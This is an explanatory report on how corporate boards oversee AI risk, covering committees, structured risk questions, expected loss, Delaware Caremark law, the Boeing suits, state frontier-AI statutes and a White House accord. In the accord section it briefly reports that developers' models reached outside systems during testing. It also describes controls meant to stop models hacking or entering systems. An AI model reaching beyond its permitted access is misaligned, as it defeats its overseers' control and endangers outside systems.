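# How Corporate Boards Oversee AI Risk, and Whether Structured Risk Questions Capture Rare Severe Failures

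## What boards oversee and what counts as a rare severe AI failure

A company's board of directors answers to its shareholders. It appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and large spending, and checks that the executives have identified the company's risks and are controlling them. This checking is called board oversight. Management, meaning the chief executive and the managers below, runs the controls. When a company uses artificial intelligence (AI) to approve loans, pay suppliers or write software, or builds the models that other companies use, the board oversees the risks of those systems too.

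Boards oversee AI risk mostly by asking management a set of questions, often the same ones each time, and reviewing the answers. This is a reasonable way to track recurring problems, since a bad answer in one quarter can lead to a repair before the next. It is much less clear that the method would reveal a failure that is very unlikely in any one year but ruinous if it happens, and the company may not survive to learn from it.

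### Part-time directors and what they know

The *2025 US Board Index* (2025), from the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, found that boards of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had an average of 10.7 directors, most of them independent of the company. These boards met 7.1 times a year on average, down from 8.1 in 2015, and about a third met five times or fewer. In Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024), public company directors reported spending 242 hours a year on board duties. That is about six working weeks to cover accounts, pay, succession and acquisitions as well as AI.

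Directors largely know what management tells them. Jørgensen and Heide (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, note that boards have historically depended on executives even to define what information directors received. They expect AI tools to reduce this dependence by letting directors analyse more for themselves. However, they also cite a July 2026 Deloitte finding that nearly half of public companies had yet to formally enable or standardise AI use in board work.

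Boards probably depend on management more than usual when overseeing AI risk, because many directors would struggle to tell a good technical answer from a poor one. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. Management may not have the facts either. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the US directors' association NACD, reports that only 21% of boards had audited where their company was using AI.

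Boards divide their work among committees, small groups of directors who study a subject in more depth and report back. Every S&P 500 board has an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and, in many companies, risk. It meets about eight times a year. Only 11% of these boards have a separate risk committee, according to Spencer Stuart, mostly because of regulation. The figure is 57% among financial companies and 1% among information technology companies. Risk committees are also uncommon among developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 developers' safety policies, found that a board-level risk committee provided oversight at three of them.

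Before a board can judge any answer, it has to decide how much risk is too much. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that the board has agreed the company may take. Suppose a distributor with $250 million of equity (its assets minus its debts) uses an AI system to check and pay suppliers' invoices. Its board might accept up to $1 million a year in mistaken payments in exchange for faster processing, and also rule that no single fault may cost more than $20 million. The company could stay within the annual limit for a decade without learning anything about whether a single fault could exceed the $20 million limit.

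### The three lines

The three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the usual way to classify the groups of people between the board and the system. The first line is the managers who run the operation and its controls. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, whose staff are independent of the people who run the controls. They test whether the controls work and report to the board or its committee. At the distributor, the treasury team operates the payment system and its limits, the risk department questions whether the limits are tight enough, and internal audit submits a false payment to see whether anything stops it.

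The current text of the model dates from 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) finds the model's core structure unchanged from the previous version. The earlier IIA paper describes risk and compliance specialists as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit has a stronger position because the board oversees the hiring and firing of its head, approves its plan, and can meet its head without executives present.

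However, independence does not guarantee expertise. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe that internal auditors may lack the technical knowledge for some risks, which is why most industries also bring in outside specialists. They also warn that without regular independent checks, a company's risk process can become "purely performative". A board could then receive full reports every quarter without becoming better informed about the company's risks.

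### What makes a risk question structured

A board that asks "Are we comfortable with our AI risks?" will nearly always be told yes. A structured risk question makes it harder to give an empty answer. It has four parts: a fixed wording, a named person who answers, the evidence that person must provide, and a trigger, which is the answer that sets off an action agreed beforehand. A structured question for the distributor might look like this.

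| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | What is the most money our invoice system could send to the wrong accounts before a person stopped it? |
| Person who answers | The company treasurer, by name |
| Evidence | A report, no more than 90 days old, of a drill in which staff fed the system false invoices and timed how long it took to halt payments, with internal audit watching |
| Trigger | If the figure is above $20 million, or nobody has run the drill in time, the treasurer switches the system to human approval of every payment that day and tells the committee chair |

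The fixed wording lets directors compare this quarter's figure with last quarter's. The named person cannot pass the question to a colleague, and the drill requires the treasurer to find something out before answering. The $20 million comes from the board's risk appetite. Without the trigger, a worrying answer might lead only to discussion.

Guidance for directors often supplies some of these parts and leaves the rest to the board. For example, Sandlin and colleagues list the number of unsanctioned AI tools found in audits as a useful indicator. To turn this into a structured question, a board would still have to decide who reports the number and what number requires action.

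### Rare and severe

A rare severe failure has a low probability in any one year but could cause enough harm to threaten the company or many people outside it. Both probability and harm need a cut-off, and any cut-off is partly a choice. For probability, 1% a year is convenient. S&P 500 directors have served 7.8 years on average, and a failure with a 1% annual probability has about a 92% chance of not happening in that time. Most directors would therefore finish their service without seeing it, whether or not the company had controlled it.

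Severity should be measured by the harm to people outside the company as well as to the company itself. For the distributor, any loss near $250 million is severe because it would use up the owners' equity. If a developer's model helped someone attack a power grid, the failure would be severe because of the harm to everyone else, even if the developer survived.

A failure that is rare for one company can be fairly common across an economy. If each of 500 companies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a failure every year, one will occur about every two years on average. Rarity also depends on the period considered. Campos and colleagues offer, as an example of how a developer might state its limit, "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At a constant 10% per year, the chance of at least one such event over ten years is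 65%. They also cite a far stricter limit from the US Federal Aviation Administration of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

Boards easily confuse rare severe failures with several other kinds of problem that need different treatment. Frequent small errors, such as a duplicate payment or a wrong answer from a customer service chatbot, leave a record, so management can count them and the board can watch the rate. Slow harms build up over years without any single event to report. For example, staff may rely on AI outputs until their own judgment weakens, which 35% of the directors in the PwC survey named among their main AI concerns. Events that nobody has imagined may well be rare and severe too, but no one can write a question that names them. To find these, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming,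 in which testers try to make a system do harm without a list of harms to look for.

Small errors and severe failures are sometimes hard to separate. A small error becomes a severe failure if the system makes it in a million accounts on the same night, and the duplicate payments in the distributor's log might be early signs of the fault that later empties its bank account.

### Why expected loss misleads

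The standard way to compare risks of different sizes is by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the distributor's system makes 1,000 mistaken payments a year at an average cost of $300. The expected loss is $300,000 a year. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a fault or an intruder causes the system to send out $300 million, drawn from cash and credit lines, before anyone notices. The expected loss from that risk is also $300,000 a year. By this measure the two risks are equal, and a board with limited time might reasonably give them equal attention.

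The mistaken payments cost about $300,000 every year, while the large failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying the company and otherwise costs nothing. An average is a good guide for someone who takes the same risk many times. An insurer covering a thousand distributors, for example, could expect about one claim a year and set a price for it. The average is a poor guide for the distributor itself, because a single loss it cannot pay would put it out of business.

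The measure also leaves out harm to other people. The owners can lose only their $250 million, so the other $50 million falls on lenders and suppliers. If the failure were ten times larger, at $3 billion, the owners' expected loss would be the same. This matters most for companies whose AI systems could hurt many people outside the company, because harm beyond a certain size does not appear in the company's accounts.

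Suppose that requiring a person to release every large batch of payments would prevent the big failure, at a cost of $500,000 a year. Compared with an expected loss of $300,000, the control looks like a waste of money, but that estimate leaves out some losses. If the business is worth $1 billion to its owners as a going concern, and the failure would end it, the expected loss is nearer $1 million and the control pays for itself. That result depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, and nobody at the distributor has the data to tell one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. At one in ten thousand, the expected loss falls to about $100,000 and the control looks wasteful again.

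It seems better to keep probability and severity separate. Campos and colleagues describe their preferred limit as probability times severity, but their template, a "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year", states the two separately. A board can use a limit in that form to refuse more than a certain chance of ruin, however favourable the average outcome. Many companies rate their risks on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and impact bands, which can bring back the same difficulty.

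### When a question captures a failure

A question captures a failure if asking it beforehand would have produced a true and worrying answer that the board could act on in time. The question is of no use against that failure unless the answer meets all three conditions.

The question has to cover either the failure itself or a precondition for it. The treasurer's question covers the runaway payment directly. A question about which systems can move money without human approval would cover a precondition, since someone must have granted that authority before the payment could happen. Questions about preconditions have an advantage because one precondition can make many different failures possible, including some that nobody has described.

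The person answering also has to know the truth and report it. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) argues that company-wide risks are harder to detect when departments don't share information, and cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature system for combining such information. Even when people know about a problem, they may not report it. Campos and colleagues describe how incentives to pass on good news at each level of management can leave senior executives with a small fraction of the information they need. If four levels each passed on a piece of bad news 70% of the time, it would reach the top about one time in four. Sandlin and colleagues warn of "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set its terms. A management team that chooses both the questions and the evidence comes close to that.

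Finally, the board has to be able to act in time. Boards meet about seven times a year, or roughly every seven weeks, but a payment system can empty an account overnight. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks through software with limited human approval, can leave even less time. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that boards ask for reports on AI monthly or even every two weeks. More frequent reports help with risks that build up over several months, but for faster ones the trigger has to let someone in the company act without waiting for a meeting. The board also needs the authority to act. At most of the 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, chief executives kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, without sufficient challenge from the board.

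Each later step in a board's work tests one or more of these conditions: choosing the committee, drafting the questions, rating the risks, reading the evidence and looking for risks the questions did not cover.

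## What the law and voluntary commitments ask of directors

The corporate lawyer Patrick Meson notes in a survey of AI oversight law that roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's courts therefore largely decide what an American board owes its company, and they require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's main risks. California, New York and the European Union have added rules for developers of the most capable models, and in September 2026 six developers signed a voluntary accord on oversight with the White House. These rules deal mostly with committees, reports and records, and much less with whether the reports would reveal a rare severe failure.

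### The Caremark duty

A Caremark claim is a lawsuit alleging that directors acted in bad faith by failing to set up a system for monitoring the company's risks, or by ignoring the one they had. The name comes from a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases, approved a modest settlement and set out when directors could be liable for failing to oversee a company. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff (Ervine, 2026, *Duty of Oversight*).

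Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* distinguishes two ways shareholders can bring the claim. They can allege that the directors never tried to set up a system for reporting risks to the board (a missing-system claim), or that the directors had a system but consciously ignored its warnings, which lawyers call red flags (an ignored-warning claim).

Both claims require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence isn't enough. If the board of the distributor whose AI system pays its suppliers had discussed the chance of a runaway payment and wrongly judged it to be tiny, the directors would probably not be liable. They would be more likely to be liable if they had never arranged to hear about the payment system, or if they had read an audit report that false invoices were getting through and deliberately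 done nothing.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty. Directors owe a company both care, which means being diligent and informed, and loyalty, which means acting in the company's interest. The court reasoned that directors who knowingly neglect their duties are not acting in good faith, and that loyalty requires good faith. Delaware lets companies adopt a charter clause that protects directors from paying damages for breaches of care, and many have done so. The clause doesn't cover breaches of loyalty, so a director who loses a Caremark claim may have to pay damages personally, although such claims are very hard to prove.

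Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. They must normally ask the board to sue first. To skip that step, they have to show that so many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability that the board could not judge the request fairly. Most cases end at this stage, before trial. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, and shareholders often draw those facts from minutes and board papers, which they have a right to inspect. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers reached trial in July 2025. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes it as perhaps the first of these claims involving a public company director to do so. The parties settled on the trial's second day.

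Damages in a Caremark suit go to the company, so they are based on the company's loss. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it costs the company money, a weakness that expected loss shares.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for risks central to a business. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received positive listeria tests for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no process that required anyone to report food safety problems to it. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains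 that the court held that nominal compliance with regulations did not imply that the board had monitored food safety. The board also could not rely on managers to decide whether to raise the subject. According to a summary on JD Supra, the court said Caremark would be "a chimera" if discretionary reports were enough for a risk that is "essential and mission critical".

After *Marchand*, directors need some fixed way of hearing about mission-critical risks, whether or not management wants to raise them. A structured risk question is one way. If Blue Bell's board had asked at every meeting whether any plant had tested positive for listeria, an honest answer would have alerted directors to the contamination well before the outbreak.

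A 2023 ruling involving McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to executives for the areas they manage. The distributor's treasurer, who answers the board's question about runaway payments, could therefore face a claim for knowingly ignoring warnings about them.

### Two suits against Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over how they oversaw safety. According to Meson, the shareholders alleged that no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board received no regular safety reports, and that it failed to act after the first crash. The parties settled that year for $237.5 million, one of the largest settlements of its kind, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

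Boeing then rebuilt its oversight, partly under agreements with the Justice Department and the aviation regulator. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), it created an aerospace safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and a safety organisation that reported to that committee and to the chief engineer.

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet over Portland, Oregon, injuring several people. Investigators found that workers had removed its bolts to repair other defects and had neither replaced them nor recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026), they argued that a company that reforms after misconduct and then fails again should face stiffer liability. Zurn, by then a justice of the state's Supreme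 Court but sitting in Chancery for the case, dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. Nelles, Traps and colleagues report that the dismissal was in full and with prejudice, which means the shareholders cannot bring the same claims again.

| | 737 MAX suit (2021 ruling) | Door-plug suit (2026 ruling) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | Independent directors with relevant expertise |
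| Safety reports to the board | No regular reports | Three years of reports, presentations and updates |
| Response to warnings | Allegedly none after the first crash | The board agreed to slow production |
| Result | Claim went ahead, then settled | Dismissed |

The main difference was the reporting system. In 2021 the shareholders could point to its absence, but in 2026 they had to argue that the directors had ignored the information they received, with the reports themselves as evidence. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, quote the court's description of "ninety-five pages of allegations" drawn from routine board material. The court saw those pages as showing a board that was doing its job, and it refused to treat "the volume and depth of Boeing's reporting" as evidence of disloyalty. This seems right, and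 useful for anyone who wants boards to ask difficult questions, because directors would have a good reason to ask for fewer written warnings if every one could later be used against them.

The court also set a demanding test for red flags. Ervine reports that a warning must be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that followed, and that a general risk is not enough. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company and relate closely to the harm, and the directors must have consciously ignored it. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the ruling as reducing directors' exposure to liability.

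The board received reports of supplier problems, inexperienced workers and weak quality control. These are plausible preconditions for a mistake like the missing bolts, but they are common in manufacturing and did not point to door plugs. A count of recorded defects would not have included the bolts, because there was no record that they were missing. Asking how often inspectors found unrecorded work might have come closer to revealing the problem, though that question is easy to think of in hindsight.

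The similarity test makes sense for deciding whether directors acted in bad faith, but it would be a poor guide to which warnings deserve a board's attention. An unprecedented failure may have no closely similar warning, so the board may see only general signs of weakness.

### Whether AI is mission-critical

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The CLS Blue Sky Blog's page on the duty of oversight listed no such ruling by early December, although a blog could miss one. For now, lawyers have to reason from cases about other products, such as ice cream and aircraft.

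To decide whether an AI system is mission-critical, Meson would ask whether it bears materially on a risk at the core of the business, such as money laundering at a bank. Meson thinks a duty of board-level oversight "almost certainly applies" to companies that use AI for money-laundering checks, credit decisions, hiring or insurance underwriting. A company stays responsible even when it buys the system from someone else. Meson cites a market analysis in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability at the monthly subscription fee. The argument is simpler for a company that sells AI models, because the models are its core business.

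However, most of the cases in which courts have called a risk mission-critical involved a specific body of law, such as food safety or aviation rules, and the United States has no general federal AI statute. Courts also give directors wide latitude over ordinary business risks, but no discretion to break the law. In a suit over the software company SolarWinds, whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of customers, the court accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for such a business. It still dismissed the claim in 2022 because the shareholders had shown neither a breach of law by the company nor bad faith by its directors. As the Harvard University essay notes, the court suggested that liability without a legal violation might require "an extreme hypothetical". According to the essay, some AI risks could be extreme enough.

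The case for treating AI as mission-critical seems strong where a serious error would also break an existing law, as in lending or hiring, and at companies that build frontier models. It looks weaker for a tool that drafts marketing copy. The distributor falls in between, because paying suppliers is essential to its business but no regulator supervises those payments. Its directors would be unwise to wait for a court to settle the question, since a quarterly report on the payment system takes little work.

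In Meson's reading, the duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise the company's reliance on a model. They don't need to understand how the model works. A board could do all of this and still not know whether the validation covered the failure that would ruin the company.

### Statutes for frontier developers

Since 2025, legislators have begun to pass the specific laws that were missing, at least for frontier developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are binding. In the EU, developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The training thresholds in the table are the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

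| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice (safety chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident | The same | No single figure; developers define their own risk tiers |
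| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; the European Commission has had power to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 |

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the text close to California's law. Both states require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and what internal governance ensures that they do. Neither state requires companies to create a particular board committee.

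SB 53 contains one rule that directly involves directors. Large developers must give the staff who handle safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is a sensible way to keep bad news from getting lost on its way up through management, but it works only if someone inside the company has noticed the danger and is willing to report it.

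The EU code covers boards in more detail. Signatories assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk to the board in its supervisory role or to another independent body, and the code gives a risk or audit committee as an example. They make executives and operating teams responsible for managing those risks, and internal or external auditors, if they have any, responsible for assurance. This division closely resembles the three lines model.

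Both state laws define how severe a catastrophe must be, but give no probability at which a developer has to stop. They cover risks that are "foreseeable and material" and leave the developer to decide what that means. The EU code requires developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A board at one of these companies therefore has to decide whether to accept a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe, or only one in a million. The distributor falls outside all three regimes. Its $300 million runaway payment would also be well under the $1 billion threshold, even though it would destroy the company.

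The fines in the two states are small for a company the size of OpenAI. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The laws may matter more through private litigation. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that plaintiffs suing OpenAI over a hacking incident cited California's act to argue that a model's autonomy is no defence. A clear breach of either law would also give shareholders in a Caremark case the legal violation that the SolarWinds plaintiffs lacked.

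Federal law could still change this. Congress has tried to override state AI rules but was at an impasse at the end of September 2026, according to Duball. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a federal framework, proposed by OpenAI in June, that would codify recent and pending state laws.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House later listed as its parent, SpaceX. Several developers had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing.

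webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
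2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that run the controls and the internal and external auditors, receives their reports, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

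The committee may be the most important change for boards. Under the accord, directors should hear from both the people who run the controls and the people who test them. If their accounts differ, the committee can ask about that specific difference. A board that hears only from the chief executive would probably never learn of it.

Critics object that nobody can enforce any of this. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

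Avani Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that excludes the most serious risks, and still meet the commitment. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. This gap matters especially for rare severe failures, because a narrow audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still miss them.

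The signatories reply that they had to begin somewhere. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord a start, and its text says that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, but the accord itself calls for outsiders to examine them.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so the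 first committee meetings could take place before any auditor has reported. The directors would then be reviewing little beyond management's plans.

The accord might still acquire some legal force through Caremark, though no court has tested this. The Harvard University essay suggests that courts may treat a risk as mission-critical partly because non-binding industry rules indicate a duty to act on it. A board that signed up to four layers of control and then never convened its committee would struggle to argue that it saw no need for oversight.

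### Good faith and finding failures

Delaware law requires a good-faith effort from directors and, in Wachtell Lipton's words, "neither omniscience nor infallibility". This standard is reasonable because a failure with a 1% annual probability can happen even at a company with excellent controls. If courts judged directors by outcomes, they would punish unlucky boards along with negligent ones, and few sensible people would agree to serve.

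A process that merely looks thorough can pass the same legal test as one that would find a rare failure. Suppose the boards of two distributors ask their treasurers the same question about runaway payments every quarter. One treasurer runs a drill that imitates a determined thief. The other tests the system with a few duplicate invoices and honestly reports a small figure. The minutes would look much the same, and both boards would probably satisfy a court, but only the first would know much about its risk.

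The threat of a lawsuit also does little to correct this, because a Caremark claim normally follows a loss. Most directors will leave the board before a rare failure happens, so nobody will examine how well they watched for it.

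## Assigning AI oversight to the board and its committees

Delaware law requires a good-faith system of oversight but lets the board decide which directors run it. The full board can hear management's answers about AI, or it can assign the work to an audit, risk or technology committee, or to one created for AI safety. The choice affects how much time and knowledge directors bring to those answers, and whether they can stop an AI system.

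### Where the work can go

Most boards begin overseeing AI as a full board. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 62% of 146 respondents reported that their board had set aside time for all directors to discuss AI, and 49% reported time in committee meetings. The full board is the right place for strategic decisions. If the distributor's managers want an AI system to take over all supplier payments, every director should have a say in whether the savings justify the risk. The full board is less suited to checking the treasurer's drill report, because its agenda is usually full and, with so many directors in the room, each can assume that somebody else has read the report closely.

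When boards delegate AI oversight, they usually choose the audit committee. Niemann, of the accounting firm EY, reviewed the 2025 filings of 80 companies in the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. About 40% had assigned AI to at least one committee, up from 11% a year earlier. Morrison (2025) reports in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* that 21% named the audit committee. Audit committees already oversee internal audit, and their members are used to asking for evidence.

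However, audit committees are also busy. At 78% of the companies in EY's review, they oversaw cybersecurity as well. If a committee meets eight times a year and spends 20 minutes on AI each time, AI gets two hours and 40 minutes a year. Audit committees also spend much of their time on past events, because accounts describe a past period. A $300 million runaway payment that has never occurred will not appear in any accounts.

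Few companies outside finance have a risk committee, although one seems well suited to overseeing rare severe failures because it considers future risks and often advises the board on risk appetite. Where one exists, AI may be only one of many risks it oversees, and directors who understand credit losses may not know what to ask about a language model. The committee also needs its own access to internal audit, which normally reports to the audit committee.

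Technology committees are more likely to have directors who know what to ask about AI. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 15% in 2021. But the same committee may also oversee the company's AI investments, and directors who have been pressing managers to adopt AI faster are poorly placed to ask whether a system should be switched off.

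Adding a technology committee can also split responsibility for AI oversight. Suppose the distributor's technology committee hears that the payment system is 99.9% accurate, while its audit committee hears that the treasury team checks the accounts every morning. Both reports are true, but neither committee asks how much money could leave the company overnight, because each thinks the other is overseeing that risk.

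A dedicated AI safety committee avoids most of these problems. Its members can have technical backgrounds, and they don't have to divide their time between AI and the accounts. The main danger is that other directors may stop thinking about AI once the committee exists. The cost is also hard to justify at smaller companies. The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition* (2025) found that nearly half of companies in the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the US stock market, had three or fewer board committees.

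For a company like the distributor, the audit committee is probably the best choice, provided that at least one member understands the systems and the full board sets the loss limits. A developer of frontier models has a much stronger case for a separate committee, because a severe failure could come from its main product. In both cases, one committee should be responsible for overseeing the risk of the worst failures, even if others contribute. Many companies have not assigned responsibility this clearly. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) surveyed 200 executives involved in AI governance at companies around the world and found that just under half said their company had fully allocated responsibility for AI across its functions, senior executives and board.

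### What the charter should state

A committee's charter sets out its duties and powers. Only 27% of respondents to the 2025 NACD survey said their board had written AI into a committee's charter. Niemann found that audit committees were less likely than other committees to have AI responsibilities in their charters, even though boards assign them AI oversight most often. If the charter doesn't cover AI, oversight depends on whether the committee's current chair takes an interest.

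A charter for the distributor's audit committee might include these terms.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every AI system that can move money, sign contracts or change customer records, whoever supplied it. The committee considers harm to lenders, suppliers and customers as well as to the company. Any AI risk without an owner belongs to this committee. |
| Access | The head of internal audit and any independent assessor meet the committee without executives twice a year, and send it their reports when they send them to management. |
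| Meetings | Every quarter, and within 48 hours of a serious incident or an answer that reaches its trigger. |
| Power to stop | No AI system gains new authority to move money until the committee approves. Between meetings, the chair can suspend a system. |

The scope depends on what a system can do, because a list of AI products would soon be out of date. The rule about risks without an owner is meant to prevent cases where neither of two committees oversees a risk. It also helps with risks that appear after the board approves the charter, since somebody has to deal with them before the next revision.

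Direct access matters most when management is wrong about its own controls. If the treasurer sees internal audit's report first, he or she can soften it, perhaps with good intentions. Management can also weaken an independent assessment if the assessor's contract lets it choose the scope and edit the findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the 12 developers committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference. Seven scored zero for involving internal audit, and a committee learns little about AI systems by meeting auditors who never examine them.

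A committee can stop a system by vetoing it or by withholding a required approval. A veto works only if the committee notices the problem, whereas an approval rule makes managers bring the committee evidence before the system can go ahead. The approval rule seems better for rare severe failures, because there may be no sign of a problem beforehand. But it is slower, and a committee that had to approve every chatbot would soon approve them all without reading the evidence. The distributor's charter therefore requires approval only for new authority over money.

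Boards already approve large acquisitions and loans without managing them day to day, and switching on a system that could lose more than the company's equity is a decision of similar size. Some directors would still object that stopping a system is management's job. The objection has some merit, because part-time directors cannot run a payment system, and overruling managers too often would blur who is accountable.

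### What boards disclose

The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025 (The Conference Board, 2026). Disclosure of board oversight has grown more slowly. In EY's review, 48% of the 80 companies cited AI as part of the board's risk oversight, up from 16% a year before. The figure is far lower among smaller companies. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 8% of 3,048 US companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI.

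Estimates of directors' AI expertise vary so widely that they are hard to use.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | Disclosed AI expertise among S&P 500 directors, 2025 | 2.7% |
| ISS | Companies with at least one AI-skilled director, out of 3,048 | 16% |
| Niemann | Fortune 100 companies that mention AI in directors' qualifications, out of 80 | 44% |
| Morgan Stanley | S&P 500 companies with at least one AI-skilled non-executive director, June 2026 | 68% |

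Some of the gap comes from company size and from whether directors or companies are counted. The rest probably comes from how expertise is defined. Niemann notes that the AI experience in directors' biographies ranged from building AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics, and that most companies that added such experience did so for directors already on the board. Some of those directors had surely learned something new, but others may have only updated their biographies.

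Directors and executives are less confident than the highest of these figures suggest. The Conference Board also surveyed 130 executives working in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship (Morrison, 2026, *AI Governance*). Only 23% considered their board highly fluent in AI, and 25% thought it had low fluency or none. Boards do not seem to be recruiting to fill this gap. Most directors in PwC's 2026 survey wanted stronger AI skills on their board, but only 27% rated specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity as very important in a new director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture.

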